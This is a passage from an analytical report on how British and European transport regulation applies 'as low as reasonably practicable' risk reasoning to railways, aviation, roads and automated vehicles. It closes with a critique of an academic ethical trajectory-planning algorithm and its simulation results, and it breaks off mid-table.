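Heavy rain can wash earth and stones onto a track. After a derailment at Carmont in Scotland in 2020, Network Rail imposed more speed restrictions in severe weather, commonly 40 or 50 miles per hour, and the delays were expensive. Network Rail now has a tool, PRIMA, that recommends a speed to control-room staff. PRIMA is probably the closest the railway has come to putting ALARP into software that helps choose how a vehicle moves.

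PRIMA compares the cost of slowing trains with the derailment risk avoided, and requires them to slow down unless the cost is more than three times the safety benefit. It first subtracts from that benefit what Network Rail calls "knock-on risk", such as the danger from crowded platforms when trains run late. Suppose a restriction costs £20,000 in disruption and avoids £9,000 worth of derailment risk, but adds £4,000 worth of risk on platforms. The safety benefit is then £5,000, and because the cost is four times that, Network Rail may leave the speed alone. If the knock-on risk were ignored, the ratio would be about 2.2 and the trains would have to slow down.

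ORR doubts that this is lawful. Its review of the industry says that companies may not offset one risk against another and must control each as far as is reasonably practicable. But the review also cites HSE guidance that a company should deduct any risk transferred from the same hazard. It is hard to say whether crowding caused by a speed restriction counts as the same hazard as a landslip. ORR's *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) offered up to £10,000 for an expert opinion on whether PRIMA complies with the 1974 Act.

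RSSB, which helped develop the tool, is more confident. In March 2026, Gilmartin's *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* presented PRIMA as a good example of RSSB's approach to safety decisions. RSSB's view makes sense, since a restriction is bad if it injures more people on platforms than it saves on trains. ORR is concerned that a company could use a speculative risk elsewhere to avoid dealing with a known one. Assessing the risks separately prevents this, but it can miss the harm that a safety measure causes.

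ORR also questioned PRIMA's method of lowering the speed in steps of 10 miles per hour and recalculating the threshold at each step. Suppose that slowing trains from 100 to 60 costs £25,000 and brings £10,000 of benefit, a ratio of 2.5. Slowing them from 100 to 50 costs £32,000 and brings £11,000, a ratio of 2.9, which still passes. But the step from 60 to 50 costs £7,000 and brings £1,000, a ratio of 7, which fails. A step-by-step test stops at 60, while a single comparison with the normal speed would require 50. ORR says the stepped method seems contrary to normal expectations. The method has some support in the idea of ALARP, which concerns the sacrifice needed for each further reduction in risk, but its result depends on the size of the steps.

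### Aviation

An aircraft manufacturer must meet numerical targets before an authority will certify its design. In Europe and Britain the requirements for large aeroplanes are in a code called CS-25, and the United States has a close equivalent. A "catastrophic" failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the code, it must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The official guidance gives the probabilities per flight hour.

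| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Discomfort or possible injuries, heavier workload for the crew | No more than about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | No more than about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | No more than about 1 in a billion |

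The authorities derived the last figure from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once in every million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided this accident rate equally among them. In a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, one failure condition at the limit would occur about once in 333 years, and 100 such conditions would together cause an accident about every three years.

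The authority sets these targets, and a manufacturer that misses one cannot usually defend itself by arguing that an improvement would cost fifty times its benefit. A manufacturer that meets the target doesn't have to look for further reductions, however cheap they are. Under ALARP, by contrast, a manufacturer can leave a fairly high risk in place if reducing it would cost far too much for the benefit, but it must make cheap improvements even when the risk is already low.

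A fixed target is easier to enforce, but it depends heavily on how engineers classify each failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated unintended activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it. Pilots failed to do so in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The design could appear to meet its target because Boeing had chosen the wrong one, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

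ALARP plays a larger part once an aircraft is in service. International rules require airlines to run a safety management system, a continuing process for finding and controlling hazards. The airline is then the duty-holder, under a senior executive called the accountable manager. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority recommends a grid that rates each risk by likelihood and severity. The airline must not accept risks in the worst part of the grid, and it must reduce those in the middle until they are as low as reasonably practicable.

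An airline that wants to fly to an airport with a short runway might train its crews specially, limit the landing weight or refuse to land in strong crosswinds. If it can find no other practical measure, the accountable manager may accept the remaining risk and sign for it. This is a looser test than gross disproportion, because the airline does not have to put a price on a death or show that the next measure would cost several times its benefit. The authority's inspectors mainly check whether the airline's system for managing risk works, though they can restrict the airline if it does not.

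Neither instrument covers people on the ground in much detail. The severity categories for design describe effects on the aircraft, its crew and its other occupants. Britain has protected people near runways mainly through planning policy. For many years it restricted new building where a resident's chance of being killed by a crashing aircraft exceeded about 1 in 100,000 a year. Where the chance exceeded 1 in 10,000, which is also HSE's upper limit for the public, the government expected airports to offer to buy the homes. The government set this figure as a limit on individual risk, so an airline could not offset a resident's danger against its passengers' safety.

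### Roads

National Highways, the state-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, uses ALARP in a design standard called GG 104. Designers identify a scheme's hazards and consider three groups separately: workers, road users, and others such as people living beside the road. The 1974 Act protects the workers, but the statutory duties towards road users are weaker. The Infrastructure Act 2015 requires National Highways to have regard to their safety, and the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires local authorities to study accidents and take the preventive measures they think appropriate.

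Road safety decisions also get weaker outside review than railway ones. ORR can prosecute a railway company for failing to control a risk, but it does not regulate safety decisions on England's major roads. It monitors whether National Highways is meeting its safety target and reports on its performance each year. A highway authority can therefore use ALARP as a method without having to convince anyone who could reject its conclusion.

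Judging safety by collective risk can allow some people to become less safe, as the conversion of motorway hard shoulders into traffic lanes shows. National Highways aimed for each converted road to be at least as safe overall as before. In 2020 a government review found that these "smart motorways" lowered the risk of collisions between moving vehicles but raised the risk that a moving vehicle would hit a stopped one. Collective risk could therefore fall while people whose cars broke down in a traffic lane became less safe. Even HSE's limit on individual risk might not prevent this, because each driver breaks down so rarely that the added danger would hardly change their average yearly risk. The government cancelled all new smart motorways in 2023, citing cost and a lack of public confidence.

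Road appraisal uses much the same value of preventing a fatality as the railway but applies a different rule. Suppose a new barrier costs £5 million and prevents one expected death, a benefit valued at about £2.5 million. A railway company with a disproportion factor of 3 would have to build it. In a road appraisal, the barrier costs twice its safety benefit, so other schemes would probably be chosen over it. The appraisal also counts shorter journeys as a benefit, whereas RSSB's guidance on reasonable practicability counts only health and safety. A faster road can therefore be worth building even if it is slightly more dangerous.

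Drivers are held to a different standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that. The court takes account of the road, the weather and what the driver knew. A driver who passes a parked van at the 30 mph limit does not have to prove that the delay from driving at 20 mph would have been grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A civil court does not expect perfect judgment from a driver in a sudden emergency that the driver did not cause.

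The Highway Code comes closer to a rule about risk to others. Since 2022 it has said that people in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger they pose. But this guidance sets no threshold and doesn't specify how much extra risk a driver should accept to spare a pedestrian. An employer with delivery drivers does have an ALARP duty under the 1974 Act. The duty covers matters such as realistic schedules and well-maintained vans, but the driver decides each manoeuvre.

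### What ALARP decisions depend on

Where ALARP works well, a particular person or organisation has to justify the risk. At a level crossing, Network Rail must assess the danger even though walkers, drivers and councils all influence it. On an ordinary road, the driver controls the speed, the carmaker designs the brakes and the council decides the layout, but nobody has to show that the combined risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

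That person or company also needs time and reasonably stable data. British Rail tried ATP on two lines before it estimated the cost for the network, and RSSB has kept a model of railway risk for more than 20 years. Newer measures are harder to assess. When Network Rail changed how its staff worked near moving trains, it told Arup that it could not measure the costs and benefits of many of the changes before piloting them.

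Someone must also be able to reject the duty-holder's case. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, which Holmes, an HSE official, wrote in a personal capacity, describes industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, in which operators must submit a risk assessment and HSE can withhold a licence or stop the work. ORR more often intervenes later. In 2019, days after an accident killed track workers at Margam in Wales, it issued Network Rail with two improvement notices, which are legally binding orders to correct a breach. After agreeing on a plan with ORR, Network Rail concluded that it had to comply, and it never tested whether the measures were reasonably practicable. Arup found that the safety benefits alone would not have justified the programme.

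In that case the regulator effectively set the threshold, although the law required the company to judge what was reasonably practicable. Public authorities also set it when they require TPWS by a fixed date, define a probability for aircraft failures or limit the risk to people living near a runway. The transport department influences the threshold less visibly by endorsing the value of preventing a fatality. But the duty-holder chooses the disproportion factor and has to defend it. ScotRail does this with a factor of 3, and an airline does it less formally when its accountable manager accepts a risk.

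PRIMA falls between these arrangements. Control-room staff need a train speed while the storm is approaching, so they cannot prepare a new ALARP case each time. Network Rail had to decide the factor, the treatment of knock-on risk and the size of the steps in advance. ORR has therefore asked about the tool itself, including whether Network Rail could show after a major accident that the tool had been "suitable and sufficient".

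## What automated-vehicle law says about acceptable risk

When Britain set out to write a law for automated vehicles, it could have given them the same ALARP duty as the railway. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform, considered this option in their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2020). They compared ALARP with three standards based on human drivers.

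| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as reasonably practicable | Every further safety measure, unless it is clearly unreasonable | Little good practice exists for a new technology |
| Careful and competent driver | Avoiding any collision that such a driver could avoid | Such drivers rarely crash, so a high bar may delay a useful technology |
| No fault accident | Never driving in a way that would make a human driver liable in negligence | Written rules miss much of what a court would consider |
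| Positive risk balance | Fewer casualties overall than human drivers cause | Nobody can measure this reliably before vehicles are in wide use |

Under the human standards, as under the fixed targets for aircraft, a vehicle that reaches the required level of safety has done enough. The Commissions wanted ALARP to apply as well: if a manufacturer could make a car safer than a careful and competent driver, it should, provided the measures were not disproportionate to the risk. (They left out the word "grossly", and noted elsewhere that later cases had drawn back from requiring disproportionate measures.)

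The Commissions also had doubts about applying ALARP to roads. Developers have to consider a huge range of situations, and existing good practice covers few of them. Roads are also much more dangerous than workplaces. In Great Britain in 2019, 1,752 people died on the roads and 111 died at work. Almost everyone would bear some risk from automated vehicles, while some of the benefits would go only to their users. The danger of roads is a weak objection, since ALARP requires developers to do more where the risk is higher. The uneven spread of benefits is a harder problem, because comparing total cost with total safety doesn't show whose safety has changed.

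The Commissions illustrated the no-fault standard with a case much like the opening example, in which a child runs out from between parked cars. Mobileye, which develops automated driving systems, has written mathematical rules under which a vehicle is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it was going at a reasonable speed and braked at once. Courts can be stricter. In Jackson v Murray (2015), a car doing 50 mph where the limit was 60 hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind a school minibus. The driver was liable because he had not slowed down when he saw the bus and was not keeping a proper lookout. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, but the UK Supreme Court reduced this to 50%. A car that kept to the limit and braked instantly could therefore still be at fault for how it drove before the emergency.

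Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made the best argument for the weakest standard, a positive risk balance. In their model, releasing automated vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, saves many more lives over 15 years. The result depends partly on how quickly the early vehicles improve. The model also counts only total lives saved, so it cannot show whether the people saved would be cyclists or passengers.

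### Objections to ALARP

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked which human standard was best and, in a separate question, how vehicles could be made as safe as reasonably practicable. They never asked people to choose between ALARP and the human standards. Their analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), reports that of 89 respondents, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 chose the careful and competent driver, and five chose the no-fault standard. The other 38 wanted a variation, a mixture or something else.

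Most of the 78 answers about ALARP dealt with practical matters such as testing, software updates and road markings. Two law firms objected to the test itself. Burges Salmon complained that the test came from superseded mining legislation, had no statutory definition and carried "too much interpretational 'baggage'". The firm predicted "significant safety and efficiency problems" if Parliament used the phrase without defining it. BLM thought the test "lacks any measurable or practicable meaning" and might produce an inconsistent, and therefore illusory, standard.

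ALARP's mining history is a weak objection, since regulators have applied the test to railways and chemical plants for decades. BLM's complaint is more serious, because the law gives no disproportion factor. But respondents made similar complaints about the alternatives. Oxbotica, a developer, thought that none of the three human standards could be measured accurately, and insurers asked for a quantified definition of the careful and competent driver, the standard BLM itself preferred.

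Five AI, another developer, objected to combining the standards and asked what a regulator should do with a vehicle that met one standard but failed another. ALARP can be combined with a human benchmark fairly simply if the benchmark sets the minimum and ALARP governs improvements beyond it, much as HSE combines an upper limit on risk with a cost comparison. The Commissions' final proposals did not adopt this approach.

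### The careful and competent driver

The final report of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended that the transport secretary publish a measurable safety standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. Regulators would have to take the standard into account. The chapter on this standard does not use the ALARP test. The Commissions had concluded that whether the public would accept the remaining risk was a political question for ministers. They expected at least a positive risk balance, and noted that nobody in the review had argued for accepting more injuries in return for economic benefits. Respondents who wanted a specific improvement on human driving suggested figures from 5% to 75%.

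The proposals kept part of ALARP for vehicles already on the road. After a crash, the regulator could order improvements even if the fleet was meeting the standard, but it should withdraw a vehicle's authorisation only if the evidence suggested that similar incidents would push the fleet below the standard.

Parliament then passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The Act leaves ministers to explain what is acceptable in a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

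The Act also sets out who is responsible for a car with no driver. A company, normally the manufacturer or the software developer, must put the vehicle forward for authorisation and ensure it continues to meet the test. If the vehicle travels without a responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. These two companies are the obvious duty-holders.

The government published a draft Statement on 17 June 2026. The accompanying consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposed a minimum standard equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The department rejected an even higher standard because nobody had defined one, it would go beyond the emerging international rules, and it would probably delay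 vehicles that could save lives.

Some respondents had wanted a number, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department refused, arguing that early fleets will be too small and too local to produce statistically significant results, that human crash rates vary between types of road, and that police records are unreliable in some areas. It added that collision figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

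Small fleets do make a numerical safety target hard to check. In 2019 British roads saw roughly one death for every 200 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet covering 10 million miles a year would kill someone about once in 20 years, so a decade without a death would prove very little. Injuries are far more common. If the same fleet did no better than human drivers, it would be involved in about four reported casualties a year, which would give a regulator usable data as the fleet grew. The department's reasons therefore justify authorising vehicles without a numerical target, but they are weaker reasons for never setting one. The department plans to assess the fleet each year against the Act's two aims.

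The draft lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, rather than setting a number. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A great advantage of listing behaviours is that examiners can test them before a vehicle goes into service. The department also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This may not be true because, as the researcher Bryan Reimer told the Law Commissions, "humans and robots will make different mistakes".

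A benchmark based on human drivers is also little use in an unavoidable crash. The law makes allowances for drivers in a sudden emergency. If a careful and competent human might reasonably swerve either way, either manoeuvre meets the benchmark, so it gives no reason to choose the one that puts less risk on a pedestrian.

### Principle 6

The draft Statement deals with how risk is divided mainly in the sixth of its ten principles, which is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all". Under this principle, a vehicle should try to minimise the risk both to the people inside it and to everyone else on the road, without causing a "disproportionate" rise in the danger to any one group. If a hazard does arise, the vehicle should "seek to minimise the potential for harm".

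Read literally, a demand to minimise risk is stricter than ALARP, because it sets no limit on the sacrifice required. It can't be meant literally; as Mobileye told the Law Commissions, the safest vehicle is one that never leaves the garage. Some limit must apply, but the draft does not give one. A car also can't always minimise the risk to its occupants and to other people at the same time. If a swerve would protect a pedestrian but endanger a passenger, the principle requires the car to protect both and gives no way to choose between them.

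In the draft, "disproportionate" describes an increase in one group's risk, whereas in ALARP it describes the cost of a safety measure. The draft does not specify what the increase should be in proportion to. Suppose a new driving policy would save ten car occupants a year and kill one more cyclist. The increase is small compared with the ten lives saved. But if the old policy killed two cyclists a year, their risk would rise by half, and a cyclists' organisation would reasonably call that disproportionate.

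The wording also permits a proportionate increase in risk. This is weaker than the department's statement elsewhere in the consultation that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users. It is also weaker than the 2022 joint report, in which the Law Commissions expected the standard to ensure that existing groups faced no greater risk than they do now. A rule against any increase might be unworkable, since almost any change to a driving policy makes somebody slightly less safe. If the department wants to allow small increases, it needs to explain how large they can be.

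The last part of Principle 6 is the closest the British proposals come to a rule for emergencies. It most naturally means that the car should choose the manoeuvre with the least expected harm, whoever suffers it. That would lead to Goodall's problem of the two motorcyclists, in which the car always hits the one wearing a helmet. Principle 7 adds that vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians and cyclists, but it doesn't specify how much extra weight their safety should have.

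Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a behaviour to expect from automated vehicles. The department did not make this a principle, and it left explainability to other parts of the regulations. That is unfortunate, because a regulator could apply Principle 6 much more easily if a manufacturer had to disclose how its software compares one person's risk with another's.

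The transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to authorise. They are not rules for a car's individual choices, but the regulator may consult them after a collision when deciding whether to investigate or impose a sanction.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, posted its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The government does not appear to have published its own response by early December. According to the government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), ministers intend to lay the Statement before Parliament in 2027, so the wording of Principle 6 could still change.

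The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, treats reducing road danger as one of the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in the capital. After MPs debated the safety of automated vehicles in the autumn, the IMI, a professional body for the motor industry, called for compulsory competence standards for technicians who work on driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

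### Freedom from unreasonable risk

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations apply in Britain and many other countries, has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems. To show that a system is "free from unreasonable risk", manufacturers would have to run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. In June 2026 the Department for Transport said that the regulation was still awaiting adoption and that, if adopted, it was expected to come into force in early 2027.

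"Unreasonable risk" is an established term in the car industry. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines it as a risk that people would judge unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas. This definition leaves others to decide which risks are unacceptable. The UN regulation makes the term more definite by requiring, as a general concept, that an automated vehicle be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

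Both "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably practicable" depend on what is reasonable, but they require a manufacturer to show different things. To show that its finished system is free from unreasonable risk, a manufacturer demonstrates that the remaining risk is low enough. Under ALARP, it would also have to explain why it had not reduced that risk further. A safety case could easily include this explanation. A safety research programme at the University of York recommended in its response to the Law Commissions that manufacturers justify their decisions about risk case by case.

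The European Union has been more willing than Britain to suggest a number. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles mentions an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average speed of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, a little better than the British average for all traffic. But the target is for collective risk, so a fleet could meet it while making its passengers safer and pedestrians less safe.

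### German and European rules on unavoidable harm

In 2017 a German ethics commission, appointed by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules for automated driving, including guidance on unavoidable crashes. The rules require manufacturers to design vehicles so that dilemmas do not arise, as far as practically possible. If harm is unavoidable, the vehicle must put human life before animals and property.

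The rules for choosing between people are stricter. Software may not distinguish between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or offset victims against one another. People who help create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who are not involved. The commission still accepted that general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. It also thought that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation to standardise in advance.

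The ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce their number seem to conflict. The ban reflects German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the state would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. The commission distinguished shooting down an airliner from programming a vehicle long before any crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If such programming reduces every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms.

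This argument is persuasive for better brakes, which make everybody safer. It works less well for a swerve that moves risk from pedestrians to passengers. Someone who often walks and rides may gain overall from such a policy, but someone who rides every day and seldom walks may lose, in which case the policy does not meet the commission's condition. The commission's members also did not fully agree on how far programming may go to reduce the number of victims.

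In 2021 Germany added rules on avoiding and reducing harm to its road traffic act, for vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would harm some protected interest, the system must take account of the importance of each interest, with human life as the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

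The EU's 2022 regulation contains nearly the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside, so a manufacturer can't sell a car in the EU on the promise that it will always save its owner first. The regulation adds that the vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

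These rules exclude some reasons for choosing a victim, but they don't specify how to divide the risk. Suppose that braking in the lane gives the pedestrian a 20% chance of dying and the passenger a 1% chance, while swerving gives each of them a 12% chance. A car that minimises total expected deaths will brake, because braking gives 0.21 expected deaths and swerving gives 0.24. A car that minimises the highest risk to any one person will swerve, because swerving lowers that risk from 20% to 12%. Neither method uses personal characteristics or puts the passenger first, so both appear to comply with the German and EU rules.

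A car that counted the passenger's life double would also brake in this case. The double weighting would break the EU rule, but an investigator could not detect it from the crash, because a car that counted everyone equally would also have braked. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to examine the driving policy or test it in many situations.

The ban on personal characteristics plainly forbids a car to save a young person because the young have longer to live, but it is unclear whether the car may use age to estimate how badly a collision would injure someone. Accounting for an old person's frailty would make the estimate more accurate and would usually steer the car away from them, but it would also make the decision depend on age. The EU's instruction to consider vulnerability probably refers to people's position in traffic, such as being on a bicycle instead of in a car, though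 it could be read as permitting this use of age.

The British draft has no ban of this kind. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by age, sex, race, disability and other characteristics in various circumstances, and public authorities must have due regard to eliminating it when they regulate. That should make the transport secretary unwilling to authorise software that ranks people by age. A clear rule would be better, and Britain could add one without deciding how to divide the remaining risk.

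### Does the workplace duty still apply?

The 2024 Act did not replace the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and does not appear to exempt automated vehicles from it. In 2020 the Law Commissions noted that the ALARP standard also covers risks that employers impose on the general public. On the ordinary meaning of section 3 of the 1974 Act, a company that employs people and runs a driverless taxi service has an ALARP duty to the pedestrians around its cars, because its business exposes them to risk.

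No British court seems to have decided the point for an automated vehicle, but courts have applied the 1974 Act to driving on public roads. In 2020 a judge fined Renown Consultants, which supplied workers to the railway, £450,000 after two of its employees died in a van crash on the way home from a night shift. The driver had probably fallen asleep, but the offence was the company's failure to manage fatigue when organising the work, not the way the van was driven.

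Enforcement is less certain. The police usually lead the investigation of a road death, and HSE normally acts only if they find that serious management failures contributed to it. Zenzic's *CAM legal Landscape Report* (2026), a legal guide for companies in connected and automated transport, describes health and safety law as particularly significant for vehicles on private land. An HSE inspector is much more likely to visit an automated lorry inside a port than a driverless taxi in a city street.

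The duty is also harder to apply to a manufacturer that sells cars to private owners. A private owner driving to the shops is not an employer, but the manufacturer is, and its business includes updating the software of cars it has already sold. In R v Associated Octel (1996), the House of Lords interpreted an employer's "undertaking" broadly enough to include some work done by independent contractors. A court might therefore treat the continuing supply of driving software as part of the manufacturer's undertaking, though the duty's application is much less certain here than for a taxi operator.

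Authorisation under the 2024 Act would be good evidence that an operator had done enough, but probably not a complete defence. After Baker, an operator that found a danger in its own data probably could not rely on having met the careful and competent standard.

An operator in Britain therefore probably has to satisfy two standards. The 2024 Act sets a minimum based on human drivers, and the 1974 Act requires any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Both apply most naturally to choices a company makes in advance, such as where its cars operate, which sensors they carry and how fast they pass a parked van. If the company's software also fixes in advance how to weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's, that choice is part of how the company runs its business, and a prosecutor could ask the company to justify it.

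## How a vehicle estimates risk and divides it between road users

A manufacturer could most easily explain how its car weighs a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's if the car used a written formula. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) provides such a formula, along with the code that applies it. The planner is an academic design, now several years old and tested only in simulation, but anyone can inspect its steps and see which ones involve an ethical choice. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains the design more fully and repeats the tests with different settings.

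### From a path to a risk figure

The planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds, which differ in the car's final speed and in how far it moves left or right. It discards those the car can't physically drive. It also sets aside paths that lead to a predicted collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a better one exists. It then gives each remaining path a penalty score. The car follows the path with the lowest score for a tenth of a second, and the planner starts again.

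To estimate risk, the planner has to predict where other road users will be. A neural network takes a map and up to two seconds of each road user's past positions. For every tenth of a second ahead, it produces a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The chance of a collision at each moment is the share of that spread that falls within the space the car will occupy. If 10% of the spread for a pedestrian one second from now falls within that space, the chance of a collision at that moment is 10%.

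Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, who collides with B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which they come together, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

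A second formula turns this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for vehicle occupants and unprotected road users. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The estimate does not use age or sex, in keeping with the legal bans on weighing people by personal characteristics.

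This technical step required an ethical correction. In the crash records, a hit on the driver's side appeared more harmful than one on the passenger's side, because every moving car has a driver and many have no passenger. The researchers treated the two sides as equal, because otherwise the planner would have been biased toward hitting other cars on the passenger's side.

For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm at each moment, and uses the highest result as that person's risk for the whole path. Geisslinger defends this as an approximation, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. But the planner then assigns a cyclist the same risk whether the car passes close by briefly or stays equally close for two seconds.

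The figures have other weaknesses. The planner allows for uncertainty about where people will move, but not for the chance that its sensors have missed someone. Its probability distributions for where people will be can also extend beyond the road into places nobody could be, which makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, which used the same prediction network, reports that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction, which matter most in an emergency.

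The harm curve also never reaches zero, so the planner estimates some risk of serious injury to the passenger even from an impact that would barely jolt the car. This error is probably small, but it slightly overstates the danger to the passenger of hitting a pedestrian.

### The cost function

Once the planner has a risk figure for each person, it has to decide which combination of risks is best. It does this with a weighted sum:

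J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

Each J is a cost and each w is a weight that a person has to choose.

| Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|
| J_B, total risk | Adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users |
| J_E, equality | Averages the differences between each pair of risks |
| J_M, worst harm | Takes the greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, and raises it to a fixed power to bring it into line with the other terms |
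| J_R, responsibility | Multiplies each person's risk by their responsibility for it, a number from 0 to just under 1 |

The formula combines the first three terms because each gives bad results alone. Geisslinger illustrates this with examples in which a planner chooses between two options that affect two people. A planner that considered only total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm and the other no risk, even if it could instead give each a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. With only the equality term, it would choose certain infliction of the greatest possible harm on both people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one. With only the worst-harm term, it would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to each, although the second option has the lower total risk.

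The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to create it. The planner maps the area that each road user can reach physically and legally. If a cyclist could be hit only by riding outside that area, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for avoiding the collision. It also assigns drivers of motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however they behave, because their vehicles are heavy and bring more danger to the road. A responsibility of 0.5 would work like the Irish railway's rule that halves the value of preventing a trespasser's death. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of these reductions open and concede that their software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

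The preprint's equation mistakenly ends with J_B instead of J_R, which would cancel the first term, but the text makes the intention clear. A more serious error is that the preprint defines J_B as an average but J_R as a plain sum. With five road users, a person with a responsibility of 0.5 adds one fifth of their risk to the first term and subtracts half of it through the last. The cost would therefore fall as their risk rose, which would push the car toward endangering them. The dissertation corrects this by dividing J_R by the number of road users. A responsible person's risk then always adds to the cost, though less than other people's does.

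The equality term can cause a similar problem. Suppose one path gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.10 and the passenger 0.02, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.08, with the same worst harm. The second path is worse for the passenger and no better for the pedestrian, but with equal weights the planner chooses it because the smaller difference between the two risks outweighs the higher total. This can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on total risk. Real paths with exactly this effect may be rare, but ALARP could not justify choosing one, since it would raise one person's risk without reducing anyone else's or saving anyone any trouble.

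### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations made by hand. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which counted only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which did not factor in risk.

The comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner left the car's occupants with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but other road users, especially vulnerable ones, had much lower risks. The harm from simulated crashes gave weaker support for the ethical planner, because harm to third parties as a whole was about the same as under the selfish planner.

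Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from a survey and with each principle alone. Each figure below is the sum of the harm values from all simulated crashes, so a total of 15 is roughly equivalent to 15 serious injuries.

| What the planner minimised | Car's occupants | All third parties | Vulnerable road users (included in third parties) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term (standard) | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
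| Own risk only (selfish) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
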